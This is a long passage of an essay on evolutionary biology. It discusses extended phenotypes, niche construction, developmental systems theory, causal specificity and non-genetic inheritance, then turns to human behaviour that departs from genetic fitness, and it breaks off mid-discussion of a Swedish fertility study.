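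A beaver's dam is a much better candidate for an extended phenotype. It creates a lake where the beaver can swim to food and away from predators. If alleles for better dams led to more surviving young, both the dam and the lake qualify.

Whether an allele for building bigger dams spreads depends on who uses the lake. Suppose the extra work leaves a beaver with one fewer surviving kit, but the bigger lake allows four more kits to survive. If the builder's family has the lake to itself, the allele spreads. If four unrelated families share the lake equally, the builder gains one kit and loses one. The other families' extra kits are no more likely than average to carry the allele, so it doesn't spread, even though the beavers as a whole are better off. Beavers mostly live in family groups, so the first case is more realistic.

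The evidence about dams is also indirect. In the standard account, as Laland and Sterelny (2006) describe it, dam-building alleles beat alternatives that are "now defunct". If the alternatives are gone, nobody can compare beavers that have them with beavers that don't. Biologists infer that such alleles existed because dams suit beavers so well.

Dawkins denied that a human building is part of its architect's extended phenotype. Architects differ genetically, but the design of a building doesn't make its architect's alleles any more or less likely to spread. A successful design might earn an architect enough money to raise more children, which could help spread alleles that contribute to skill or ambition. That wouldn't make the building's arches an adaptation for spreading alleles, though, unless there were alleles for arches. But if our ancestors once differed genetically in how well they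 built shelters, and better shelters kept more of their children alive, those shelters would have been part of their builders' extended phenotypes.

### Why oldfield mice dig long burrows

Burrows are easier to study than dams because two species that dig very different burrows can still interbreed. Oldfield mice, which live in open country in the southeastern United States, dig a long entrance tunnel to a nest and a second tunnel that stops just below the surface. They may escape through the second tunnel when a snake enters the burrow. Deer mice, their close relatives, dig a short burrow with no second tunnel.

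Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra worked out some of the genetics of burrowing in *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice* (2013). They put each mouse in an enclosure with 700 kilograms of packed sand for 46 hours, then made a cast of its burrow. Mice that had grown up in cages and never touched sand still dug the burrow typical of their species.

The researchers then crossed a female deer mouse with a male oldfield mouse. All 13 hybrids dug escape tunnels, and their entrance tunnels were about as long as those of oldfield mice, so one copy of the oldfield alleles seems to be enough. They mated the hybrids with deer mice and got 272 young, each with an even chance of inheriting the oldfield allele at any given locus. If a full-length entrance tunnel required oldfield alleles at three loci, one mouse in eight, or 34, would be expected to dig one,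 and 36 did. Of the 272 mice, 46 per cent dug an escape tunnel in at least one of their three trials, close to the half expected if a single locus made the difference.

A search of the mice's DNA gave a similar but less clear result. Three regions affected the length of the entrance tunnel, but together they explained only about 15 per cent of the variation. In a fourth region, on a different chromosome, an oldfield allele made a mouse about 30 per cent more likely to dig an escape tunnel, but did not guarantee that it would.

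This is good evidence that burrows vary with alleles, but the evidence that the burrows help to spread those alleles is weaker. Weber and colleagues pointed out that all the oldfield alleles they found lengthened or added tunnels, as one would expect if selection had favoured big burrows. But one would expect a similar pattern in any two species chosen because one digs much more than the other, and the study didn't measure whether escape tunnels save mice from snakes.

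In a follow-up, *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution*, Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied how one region has its effect. They used repeated crosses to move a piece of an oldfield mouse chromosome, less than half a per cent of the genome, into mice that were otherwise deer mice. Mice with one copy of the piece dug burrows averaging 13.6 centimetres, compared with 11.0 centimetres for those without it.

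They also filmed mice digging in a transparent tube. Oldfield mice started sooner than deer mice and spent more time digging, which suggests a stronger urge to dig. Powerful kicks with the hind legs, which throw loose sand out of the tunnel, made up 30 per cent of the oldfield mice's digging movements, compared with 3 per cent for deer mice. The transplanted piece of chromosome raised the share of kicks from 4.2 to 7.6 per cent, but had no significant effect on how soon the mice started or how long they dug.

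Selection for long burrows could therefore have produced mice that were keener to dig, mice that were better at it, or both. If an allele for keenness and an allele for kicking each added 2.6 centimetres to the burrow and took the same effort, selection would favour them equally. Even a biologist who knew exactly how burrow length affected survival couldn't have worked out which had spread, so Harringmeyer and colleagues had to watch the mice.

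### Caterpillars that die at the top of a tree

Host manipulation is a more surprising kind of extended phenotype, because the gene and the behaviour belong to different organisms. One of the clearest experiments concerns gypsy moth caterpillars, which normally feed on leaves at night and spend the day hiding in the bark or on the ground. Caterpillars infected with a certain baculovirus climb to the top of the tree just before they die. Their bodies liquefy and release millions of virus particles, which rain helps spread.

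Hoover, Grove and colleagues, in *A Gene for an Extended Phenotype* (2011), suspected a viral gene called *egt*. It codes for an enzyme that disables one of the caterpillar's moulting hormones. They infected caterpillars with six versions of the virus:

| Version of the virus | Number | Where the caterpillars died |
|---|---|---|
| Natural strain, with *egt* intact | 2 | High up |
| *egt* disrupted by inserting another gene | 2 | At the bottom |
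| *egt* restored after disruption | 2 | High up |

Each caterpillar lived alone in a tall bottle, with food at the bottom and a mesh to climb on. The researchers disrupted *egt* by inserting a different gene in each of the two versions of the virus, so a side effect of one insertion couldn't explain both results. Restoring *egt* helped rule out accidental damage elsewhere in the virus.

All the infected caterpillars behaved similarly until late in the infection. Then those whose virus lacked a working *egt* went back down and died, while the others stayed up. So the gene seems to work more by stopping caterpillars from coming down than by sending them up.

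Hoover and colleagues suggested that low levels of the hormone might keep infected caterpillars well enough to keep looking for leaves when they would otherwise have been too ill. If so, the virus exploits an ordinary feeding habit. The caterpillar may be looking for leaves, or have no goal at all, when it behaves in a way that spreads the virus.

The experiment measured where caterpillars died, not how many others they infected, so the claim that the virus benefits depends on other evidence about how its particles spread. The result may not hold for related viruses. Ros, van Houte and colleagues (2015), in *Baculovirus-induced tree-top disease*, noted that nobody yet knew whether *egt* had the same role across baculoviruses, and set out to investigate.

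### Parasites in rats

The best-known manipulator of mammals is probably *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that infects rodents but completes its life cycle in cats. Infected rodents can lose their fear of cats, which helps the parasite get into a cat. One suggested explanation is that the parasite makes dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use as a signal, since it has genes for an enzyme involved in dopamine production.

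*The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour* (2025) describes a test of this idea in rats. The researchers engineered one line of the parasite to make moderately more of the enzyme than usual and another to make much more. They compared rats infected with these lines with uninfected rats, rats infected with the natural parasite, and rats infected with an engineered control line. The more a line expressed the enzyme's gene, the more the rats' behaviour changed.

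That supports the idea that the enzyme contributes to the change. But every engineered line, including the control, changed the rats' behaviour less than the natural parasite did. The engineering may therefore have weakened the parasite, so it is hard to tell how much of the natural parasite's effect comes from the enzyme.

### Manipulation or illness

Sick animals often behave oddly, and sometimes their behaviour happens to suit the parasite. *Parasitic mussels induce upstream movement in their fish hosts* (2025) notes that many changes in infected animals may come from stress or the host's own defences. To tell these changes apart from manipulation, researchers can try to produce the same change without the parasite.

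In a well-known example of apparent manipulation by a parasite, mosquitoes carrying malaria parasites bite less while the parasites are too immature to infect anyone, and more once the parasites are infectious. But in *"Manipulation" without the parasite* (2013), Lauren Cator and colleagues found that mosquitoes injected with dead bacteria changed their feeding in much the same way. At least in the species they studied, the change seems to be the mosquito's general response to an immune challenge.

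In *Zombies without puppeteers*, Starks (2026) makes a similar case about paper wasps. Wasps infected with the parasitic insect *Xenos vesparum* abandon their nests and gather in groups before winter, and biologists have often described them as zombies. Starks reports that a sterile nylon implant, which can't send the wasp any signals, was associated with some of the same changes, including lower energy use. He argues that biologists should assume by default that an infection triggers responses the host already had, and that the parasite benefits from them.

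This is a sensible starting assumption, though it doesn't make the extended phenotype irrelevant. An implant has no genes, so the response to it shows that no special parasite gene is needed. A parasite might still have alleles that affect how strong the response is or when it starts, and selection could then improve on what began as an accident. Starks suggests that manipulation may evolve in this way.

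General illness is a less likely explanation when the change in behaviour is very specific. Ants infected with the lancet liver fluke climb a plant and clamp their jaws onto a petal or leaf vein. According to *Ant brain metabolomics reveals contrasting purine and amine dynamics* (2026), they hold on during the cooler hours, when a grazing mammal is thought more likely to swallow them, and the change is reversible. A single larva in the right part of the ant's nervous system is enough to cause this behaviour. An ant that was merely dying would not be expected to return to normal when the day warmed up.

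Sometimes a change in the host's behaviour could benefit both the parasite and the host's genes. *The First of Us* (2025) treats leaving the nest, in ants infected with *Ophiocordyceps* fungi, as manipulation by the fungus, since it keeps the fungus away from nestmates that would destroy it. But a dying worker that stays in the nest may infect her sisters, so by Hamilton's rule selection on ants could also favour leaving. The later climb up a plant, where the fungus can scatter its spores, is much harder to explain as a benefit to the ants.

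### Niche construction

Some biologists and philosophers think Dawkins's account of the dam leaves out how the changes beavers make to their environment affect the way beavers evolve. They study niche construction, the ways in which organisms change their environments. Laland and Sterelny quote George Williams's 1992 statement that "organisms adapt to their environment, never vice versa" as an example of the view they reject.

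In the extended-phenotype account, a beaver's dam matters because it affects the spread of dam-building alleles. *What's new about niche construction theory?* objects that this account omits part of the causal explanation and discourages biologists from looking for other kinds of feedback. The lake created by the dam also changes which teeth, tails and feet are useful to a beaver, as well as conditions for other species.

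Dawkins replied in *Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended* (2004), complaining that the phrase "niche construction" covers two very different things. A beaver's dam is an adaptation that changes the environment to benefit the builder's genes. Early bacteria changed conditions for nearly all later life by filling the atmosphere with oxygen, but the oxygen was waste, and no allele spread because of its effect on the air. Dawkins proposed calling such by-products "niche changing" and keeping "niche construction" for cases like the dam, which he already counted as extended phenotypes.

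His distinction usefully stops people from treating every effect an organism has as something it evolved to do, but it doesn't account for feedback. Suppose an allele for more webbing between the toes raises the number of offspring by 4 per cent for beavers that live on lakes and lowers it by 1 per cent for those that don't. If a tenth of beavers live on lakes, the allele's carriers have on average 0.5 per cent fewer offspring. If dam-building spreads until six-tenths of beavers live on lakes, they have 2 per cent more. The lake is not an adaptation for webbed feet, but anyone who treated the number of lakes as fixed would wrongly predict that the webbing would disappear.

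The gene's-eye view allows a biologist to include this feedback. Fisher averaged an allele's effects over all the environments its carriers live in, and a biologist can let the share of those environments that are lakes change as dam-building spreads. Advocates of niche construction can fairly answer that people seldom build such models unless they already suspect that the feedback matters.

Kevin Laland, a leading advocate of niche construction theory, assessed it with several sceptics in *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014). They agreed that organisms change their environments and that these changes can matter for evolution. They disagreed about whether niche construction is an evolutionary process on a par with natural selection, partly because they used "evolutionary process" differently.

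## Developmental systems theory and the case against privileging genes, from 1985

Niche construction changes the conditions under which selection acts. Some of those conditions also shape how each organism develops, and some critics think they have the same causal status in development as genes. This argument goes back to Susan Oyama's *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985, revised in 2000), the founding work of developmental systems theory.

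Oyama attacked the idea that an organism's form exists before the organism develops. Some early naturalists took this literally and believed that a sperm or egg contained a tiny complete animal. Oyama thought that biologists who put the organism's plan in its DNA had kept the old idea and only changed the plan's location. In her view there is no plan anywhere. What genes and surroundings contribute depends on the state of the embryo at that moment, which earlier development produced.

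In red-eared slider turtles, which have no sex chromosomes, eggs kept at 26 °C hatch as males and eggs kept at 31 °C hatch as females. Temperature affects sex only during roughly the middle third of incubation, so a warm week that makes an embryo female at that stage has no effect on its sex just before hatching. Likewise, a liver cell and a nerve cell have the same DNA but use different parts of it because earlier events left them in different states. Oyama wrote of the "ontogeny", or development, of information because the effect of a temperature or a gene depends on what has already happened in development.

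If Oyama is right, it makes little sense to ask how much of an animal is nature and how much is nurture. She used "nature" for the product, the organism as it is at some point in its life, and "nurture" for the processes that produced it. In *Evolution's Eye* she defined a developmental system as a "heterogeneous and causally complex mix" of influences that produces a life cycle. The mix includes the organism itself, which contributes to its own future.

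### Life cycles as what evolves

The philosopher Paul Griffiths and the psychologist Russell Gray turned this into a proposal about evolution in 1994. In a later paper, *The Developmental Systems Perspective*, they say that textbooks usually define evolution as change in gene frequencies because selection needs differences that offspring inherit, and biologists presume that inheritance is genetic.

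Griffiths and Gray argued that organisms inherit more than genes. A young rat gets DNA from its parents, but also a womb, a nest, the contents of an egg cell and a mother that licks it. All of these recur in every generation, and the rat would develop differently without them. Griffiths and Gray therefore proposed that what evolves is the whole life cycle, together with everything that recurs and helps to rebuild it. If one version of the cycle leaves more descendants than another, it spreads, whether the two differ in DNA or in something else. Griffiths and Stotz, in *Developmental Systems Theory as a Process Theory*, stress that the basic unit is the cycle, not the collection of resources that rebuild it.

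An obvious objection is that such a system has no boundary. A shipwreck may leave a sailor with a limp for life, but nobody wants to count the shipwreck as part of what evolves. Griffiths and Gray answered that the system includes only those resources whose recurrence helps to explain features typical of the lineage. This excludes the shipwreck but includes sunlight and gravity, which no parent passes on, and they accepted that result. Embryologists can sensibly study a life cycle defined this way, but it is awkward to count in a population, because a biologist tracking which version is spreading needs something that varies.

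### The parity argument

Behind the proposal is an argument that genes have no privileged place among the causes of development. One can set it out like this:

1. Genes never produce a trait alone. Every trait also depends on other causes, such as cell structures, temperature or parental care.
2. Genes deserve a privileged place only if they play some role in development that no other cause plays.
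3. For each role that biologists have proposed, some other cause plays it too.
4. Genes therefore do not deserve a privileged place.

Everyone in the dispute accepts that genes cannot build an organism without other factors. Dawkins assumed this when he compared the genome to a recipe. The two sides have mostly argued about whether nongenetic factors also play every role proposed as unique to genes.

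Animals inherit membranes as well as genes, so being inherited, one role proposed to set genes apart, isn't unique to them. A cell can't make its membranes from DNA alone. It grows them by adding molecules to membranes it already has, which means an animal's membranes descend from those of the egg, just as its chromosomes do.

Another reason given for privileging genes is that they carry information. In the mathematical sense, one thing carries information about another if knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second. By this test, the temperature of a slider turtle's nest carries a great deal of information about a hatchling's sex, while the hatchling's DNA carries hardly any. Defenders of genes usually want a richer sense of the word, closer to the way a sentence has meaning, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they have not agreed on what that sense is.

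Things other than genes also get copied. In 1965 Janine Beisson and Tracy Sonneborn reported on *Paramecium*, a single-celled creature with rows of tiny hairs that all point the same way. Some of the cells they studied had a few rows turned back to front. When these cells divided, their descendants had reversed rows too, for hundreds of generations, without any relevant difference in DNA. New hairs form beside old ones and take their direction from them.

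The counterexamples are weaker for the last proposed role, having unlimited variants. A row of hairs can point only forwards or backwards, while a gene 1,000 units long can have any of 4^1000 sequences, about 10^602. The best counterexamples are probably the chemical marks that cells attach to DNA, such as those involved in imprinting. If each of 100 sites on a gene can have a mark or lack one, there are 2^100 possible patterns, about 10^30. But most of these patterns probably have the same few effects, such as making the gene more or less active, whereas a change of sequence can produce a different protein.

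So parity holds for some roles and is doubtful for at least one. Its weakest point may be the assumption that genes deserve special status only if they play a role that no other cause plays. A biologist could have good reason to single out DNA if it does what the other causes do, but far more often, more accurately or in more versions.

### Replicators beyond DNA, and selected signals

In 1996 Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison offered a compromise, the "extended replicator". They agreed that DNA isn't the only thing that organisms inherit and copy, but they did not want to treat every cause of development alike. On their view, a replicator is something that selection has shaped to make descendants resemble their ancestors. For example, aphids pass to their young certain bacteria that make nutrients missing from plant sap. These bacteria count as replicators because the route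 by which they reach the young evolved to deliver them. Gravity also helps to shape aphids, but it doesn't count, because it would be there whatever aphids did.

This keeps Dawkins's concept but no longer reserves it for genes. Griffiths and Gray replied in *Replicator II: Judgement Day* (1997), where they objected to leaving out resources that merely persist. Hermit crabs don't make snail shells, but their soft, coiled bodies evolved to fit them. One can accept this point and still see a difference, because a crab that inherits a slightly better way of choosing shells can pass that on, but it can't pass on a better supply of snails.

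In a 2000 paper, John Maynard Smith used the same idea to defend the language of information. He argued that a gene carries information in the richer sense because selection produced its sequence for its effects. On this view, a gene is a signal with content, roughly like an alarm call. Nest temperature also affects a turtle's sex, but it doesn't carry information in this sense, because selection didn't produce the temperature for that effect.

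The warmth of a turtle's nest is a harder case than the weather. Suppose that turtle mothers differ genetically in where they bury their eggs, and that selection favours those that choose warm places when females are scarce. The nest would then be warm partly because warmth affects the embryos' sex, so by Maynard Smith's own test the warmth would be a signal from mother to embryo. His account separates selected causes from unselected ones, but some selected causes aren't genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thought that an informal notion of information was good enough for biology, or that some future formal theory would vindicate it.

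### Causes that differ and causes that tune

Two philosophers looked for an answer in causation instead of meaning. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, distinguishes causes that could make a difference from causes that actually do in some population. A match needs oxygen to light, but if ten matches lie in the same room and only one is burning, the difference is explained by someone having struck it, not by oxygen. Similarly, a cell needs an enzyme called RNA polymerase to copy genes into RNA, which it uses as a working copy when making proteins. If all the cells have the enzyme but their DNA differs, the differences in DNA explain why their RNA differs.

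This gives geneticists a principled reason for talking about genes, but it has the same limits as Dawkins's definition of a "gene for" something. The cause that makes the actual difference depends on the population. Among slider hatchlings from many nests, temperature varies and makes the difference.

James Woodward added in 2010 that causes can be more or less specific. A radio's power switch and tuning dial both affect what you hear, but the switch only turns the sound on or off, while the dial selects among many stations. A cause is specific, in Woodward's sense, if it has many possible states and nearly every one leads to a different state of the effect. RNA polymerase works like the switch. The philosopher Marcel Weber writes in *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity* that tampering with the enzyme affects whether and how fast a cell makes a protein, but can't alter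 the protein's sequence the way changing the DNA can.

### Measuring specificity

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned this comparison into a number. They began with entropy, which measures uncertainty about an outcome:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible outcome, and the unit is the bit. A coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 16 equally likely outcomes has 4. The specificity of a cause C for an effect E is then

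I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

The hat over C means that an experimenter sets the cause instead of observing it. The formula gives how much, on average, setting the cause reduces uncertainty about the effect. Information theorists call this quantity mutual information.

In a simple example, a stretch of DNA has two variable positions, each of which can hold any of four chemical units, and all 16 possible sequences are equally likely. RNA polymerase is present half the time. When it is present, the cell makes the RNA that matches the DNA; otherwise it makes none. "No RNA" has a probability of 1/2 and each of the 16 RNAs has a probability of 1/32, so the entropy of the RNA outcome is 0.5 + 2.5, or 3 bits.

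If the experimenter sets the DNA, the only uncertainty left is whether the enzyme is present, which is 1 bit. The specificity of the DNA is therefore 3 − 1, or 2 bits. If the experimenter sets the enzyme instead, the uncertainty is 4 bits when the enzyme is present and zero when it is absent, which averages 2 bits. The specificity of the enzyme is therefore 3 − 2, or 1 bit.

The numbers change with the population:

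| DNA sequences in the population | Enzyme present | Specificity of DNA | Specificity of enzyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Half the time | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 4 | Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1 | Half the time | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 16 | Always | 4 bits | 0 bits |

Griffiths and colleagues showed that a cause's specificity isn't well defined until someone says how probable each of its states is. An enzyme that is simply present or absent can never score more than 1 bit, while DNA with 1,000 variable positions would score 1,000 if the enzyme were present half the time. DNA's large advantage depends on its sequence varying, and nearly all cells within one animal have the same DNA.

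They also found a rival to DNA in alternative splicing, which does much more than switch genes on. After copying a gene into RNA, a cell can cut out pieces and join the rest, and different cuts can produce different proteins from the same gene. The fruit fly gene *Dscam*, which is active mainly in nerve cells, has 38,016 splice variants. Across the neurons of one fly's brain, splicing scores 15.2 bits for the sequence of this protein and DNA scores zero. *Dscam* is an extreme case. For a large class of related vertebrate genes, with about 100 genes and some 150 variants of each, splicing scores 7.2 bits and DNA scores 6.6.

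Weber objects in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* that these figures treat all splice variants as equally common, which is surely false. He also thinks that biologists should compare the variation that could arise naturally without disrupting the rest of the organism, not only the variation present in one brain. Mutation can produce an enormous number of new DNA sequences, but splicing has much less potential for new variation because the enzymes that cut RNA recognise short signals in its sequence. If the enzymes changed to recognise different signals, the same RNA would be unlikely to contain them, and without them there would be no splicing.

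Weber makes a good case that DNA has greater potential than splicing, and that comparison matters for what a lineage might evolve over a million years. But it is the wrong comparison for explaining why two neurons in the same fly have different surface proteins, because the neurons have the same DNA and differ in splicing.

All these scores measure control over the sequence of RNA or protein. Godfrey-Smith argued in 2000 that genes code for the order of amino acids in a protein but not for traits such as legs or fear. A gene can have a specificity of 1,000 bits for its protein even if most possible changes to the gene either have no effect on how fast a deer runs or have the same bad effect.

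### How long non-genetic inheritance lasts

How long a difference persists also matters for evolution. Some non-genetic differences must be recreated in each generation. In 1999 Darlene Francis, Michael Meaney and colleagues studied rats whose mothers licked their pups a lot or a little. Daughters of low-licking mothers usually grew up fearful and licked their own pups little. But those fostered from birth by high-licking mothers grew up calmer and licked their own pups a lot. The difference can persist in a family only as long as each generation of mothers repeats the behavior, so a single fostering can end it.

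Other effects pass through sperm or eggs. In the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, researchers can silence a gene with a matching piece of RNA, and the gene usually stays silent in the worms' descendants for three to five generations, occasionally for more than twenty. Such inheritance seems to be rarer in mammals, which remove most of the chemical marks from their DNA soon after fertilisation and again in the cells that will become sperm or eggs.

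Plants clear fewer marks. In the eighteenth century Linnaeus described a toadflax with five-sided flowers instead of the usual lopsided ones. In 1999 Pilar Cubas, Coral Vincent and Enrico Coen found that heavy marking of one gene produces these flowers by silencing it, and that the plants can inherit the marks. In each generation of thale cress, a small weed that geneticists often study, a typical mark of the most common heritable kind has about a 6 in 10,000 chance of disappearing, while a DNA unit has about a 7 in a billion chance of mutating.

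Simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that carriers of an inherited mark leave 1 + s times as many offspring as others, and that each offspring loses the mark with probability m. While the mark is rare, it spreads if

(1 + s)(1 − m) > 1

If a mark lasts five generations on average, m is 0.2, and the mark spreads only if its carriers have over 25 per cent more offspring. Few traits give such a large advantage. With m at 0.0006, as in cress, an advantage of 0.1 per cent is enough.

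Selection can therefore act on some non-genetic differences much as it acts on alleles, though most of those found in animals so far fade too quickly. In 1966 George Williams defined a gene as any hereditary information on which selection acts several times faster than the information changes by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that things not made of DNA can meet this definition. An advantage of 1 per cent is about 16 times the rate at which marks disappear in cress, so a mark with that advantage is a gene in Williams's sense. A supporter of the gene's-eye view can welcome it as one more replicator. A developmental systems theorist can fairly answer that the view then privileges whatever lasts, and no longer DNA in particular.

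### The return of the organism

Other biologists want to put the organism back at the centre, rather than genes or wider systems. Baedke (2025), in *The Organism*, traces this movement over the past three decades. He quotes the developmental biologist Brian Goodwin, who complained in 1999 that biology had come to give organisms "no real status as centres of causal agency". Studies of development, the microbes that live in bodies and inherited chemical marks have since led many researchers to treat the organism as an active cause of its own development and evolution.

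One example is a goat that the Dutch anatomist E. J. Slijper described in 1942. It was born without usable front legs and learned to hop on its hind legs. After it died, Slijper found that its hind leg bones, pelvis and some of its muscles had an unusual form that suited this way of moving. The goat's hopping had helped to shape its skeleton. None of its ancestors had moved like that, so selection can't have favoured an allele for a hopping goat's pelvis.

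A gene-centred biologist can answer that bone grows in response to load and muscle grows with use, and that goats have these capacities because ancestors with alleles for them did better. The biologist can add that the goat's kids would have been born with ordinary goat skeletons. Both points are correct, but this goat's pelvis still differed from others because it hopped. In a 2014 debate in *Nature* on whether evolutionary theory needed a rethink, Gregory Wray, Hopi Hoekstra and colleagues argued similarly that biologists already study such flexibility, and that its advocates had yet to show how much it contributes to adaptation. In 2017 Deborah Charlesworth, Nicholas Barton and Brian Charlesworth reviewed the evidence on inherited marks and other supposed challenges, and concluded that selection on differences in DNA sequence still explains adaptation best.

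Baedke, who supports the return to organism-centred biology, thinks its advocates have two old problems to solve. They have to say what kind of internal organisation makes something an organism, and where the organism stops and its environment begins. If they blur that boundary on the grounds that organisms and their surroundings constantly shape each other, nobody can identify the supposed cause. Griffiths and Gray's account of the life cycle is open to this objection because it counts sunlight among the cycle's resources.

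He also warns against assuming that a biology focused on organisms will be more humane than one focused on genes. Some work on inherited epigenetic marks and microbes sorts people by race, and some describes them as powerless against their environments. Claiming that a grandmother's diet has fixed someone's health is as deterministic as claiming that an allele has.

### Whether genes program organisms

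In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins described genes as the programmer and the animal's nervous system as running the program, but in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) he described DNA as the program itself. Watching willow seeds drift past, he wrote that it was "raining programs". He called this "the plain truth", in a sentence that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, and added that it would be no plainer if it were raining floppy disks.

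The parity argument most seriously weakens the comparison of DNA to floppy disks. A computer exists before anyone puts a disk in it, and the same disk gives the same result in any machine of the right type. An embryo, however, builds the machinery that reads its DNA as it develops, partly by reading DNA, and the result depends heavily on that machinery. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on a mouse gene for eye development in parts of fruit flies where eyes do not normally grow. The eyes that grew on the flies' wings and legs were fly eyes, because the mouse gene had started a process whose details came from the fly.

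Biologists call a cause "permissive" when it merely lets a process go ahead, and "instructive" when it also determines what the outcome will be like. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott 2017) uses the measure of specificity to clarify the contrast. The presence of a single protein may trigger the growth of a whole body part while acting only as a switch. Much of what people call genetic instruction looks more like a switch than like the lines of a program, though the fly's other genes supplied much of the detail that the mouse gene lacked.

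Dawkins's comparison of genes to a programmer in *The Selfish Gene* holds up better. It requires only that past selection among alleles explains why animals have their dispositions, and that the alleles don't intervene later. A developmental systems theorist can agree with most of this and add that selection acted on alleles in the presence of wombs, nests and mothers, and depended on their being there. But then genes are at most one contributor to the program, and much of it is written after conception. For example, even if selection favoured rats that adjust their fearfulness to how much their mothers lick them, nobody could predict how fearful a particular rat will be without knowing how its mother treated it.

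## Human goals that depart from genetic fitness

Rich people can afford to raise more children than poor people, but in modern societies they usually don't have more. Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. Sociobiologists had assumed that individuals use good conditions to increase their share of the next generation's genes. Vining reviewed fertility data and found that people with more wealth and success tended to have fewer children.

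Families have become much smaller since then. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. The United Nations put the world average for 2024 at 2.25, about one birth fewer than in 1990, and South Korea recorded 0.75. Ignorance can't explain this, because most people know of couples with ordinary means who have many more children, and so know that they could too (Symons 1990, *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*).

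### Adaptation executors

Symons, an anthropologist, didn't think small families were a problem for Darwin's theory. He distinguished adaptations, which past selection built, from adaptiveness, which is how much a behaviour helps reproduction now. The sweet tooth that Dawkins described is an adaptation even where sugar harms people. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argued similarly that organisms behave adaptively today only because their adaptations suited past conditions and present conditions are similar in the relevant ways.

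Tooby and Cosmides wrote that organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", as quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*. An adaptation executor acts on evolved drives and rules, such as hunger or a fear of heights, and doesn't aim at fitness itself. It can still be clever, and Symons described people as active planners who imagine different futures and work towards the ones they want.

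He gives the example of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. In 1985 the anthropologist Robert Bailey reported that about half of Efe men and a third of Efe women smoked tobacco or cannabis, both of which had reached them recently. Bailey knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day for a supply that would last 12 hours. Smoking badly damaged their health. It also kept heavy smokers poor, and poorer men were less likely to find wives. The smokers planned well and worked hard for something that did not help them pass on their genes.

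Symons also argued, following Cosmides and Tooby, that no brain could work by a single general rule of maximising fitness. Such a brain would be like a chess program whose only rule was "win", which wouldn't help it decide where to move a pawn. Dawkins had thought that a species with one such instruction was possible, though none existed. Symons's argument shows that a desire for fitness wouldn't be enough by itself. It doesn't rule out an animal that had this desire along with many specific rules, just as a real chess program is designed to reach checkmate but also has rules for judging positions.

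We can look for a desire to spread one's genes by seeing what people do when following the usual cues no longer leads to offspring. Something with a goal tries other means when one fails, as a chess program that loses its queen still works towards checkmate with its other pieces. If people wanted above all to spread their genes, couples who could afford more children would give up contraception and men would compete fiercely to donate sperm, but most people who understand exactly how genes spread do neither.

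### Growing up together on a kibbutz

If desires follow cues, they should follow misleading cues too. The best-known human test concerns incest. The children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful recessive allele, so selection should favour avoiding sex with siblings. But people can't see one another's genes. In 1891 Edward Westermarck, a Finnish philosopher and anthropologist, proposed that people develop a sexual aversion to anyone they live with closely in early childhood, who is usually a sibling.

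Israeli kibbutzim, which are collective settlements, raised unrelated children of similar ages together, so the effect of growing up together could be separated from that of kinship. PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance* reprints the abstract of Joseph Shepher's 1971 study of all 65 second-generation adolescents and adults in one kibbutz. He found no sexual activity between any two who had grown up there in the same peer group. He also examined 2,769 marriages of second-generation adults across all kibbutzim and found none within a peer group, though nobody had forbidden them. This makes it very probable that the underlying rate of such marriages was below one in 900.

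This is weaker evidence of aversion than it looks. Members of a peer group were almost the same age, whereas women often marry somewhat older men, and military service introduced young people to many other possible partners. Marriage records also don't show what people felt. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, interviewed people who had grown up in kibbutz peer groups and found that attraction within the groups was common and aversion rare. They suggest that people in very close groups held back partly because a romance could have damaged the group, which none of them had chosen to join.

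Arthur Wolf's research in Taiwan supports Westermarck more directly. Some Taiwanese families adopted a young girl and raised her as a future wife for their son. Wolf studied more than 14,000 marriages and found that couples who first met on their wedding day had 25 per cent more children than couples who had grown up together, and divorced far less often. Girls adopted at a younger age tended to have fewer children. Shor and Simchai mention another possible explanation, that some adopted girls resented how the family had treated them. They also note that these couples still had quite a few children, which suggests that growing up together at most reduced their attraction.

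So Westermarck's aversion is less certain than many writers assume. But on either explanation, the kibbutz children weren't aiming at fitness. Avoiding an unrelated peer didn't protect their future children from inherited disease. In Taiwan, if Wolf is right, the aversion reduced the number of children couples had.

### Counting grandchildren

Small families might still be good for fitness in the long run. If children with few siblings get a better start and have more children themselves, their parents could have more grandchildren.

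Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and colleagues tested this idea by interviewing 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993. If it were right, men with a moderate number of children should have had the most grandchildren. In a 1995 paper, they reported not finding this pattern. Men from smaller families had more education and higher incomes, but they didn't have more children.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed families for longer. They started with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to trace their descendants through 2009. Cohort members had 1.7 children on average, compared with 3.2 for their parents.

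To estimate each person's fitness, the researchers worked out how many more children each living descendant could expect to have, multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, and added up the results. For example, a grandchild who could expect two more children would contribute 0.25 × 2, or 0.5.

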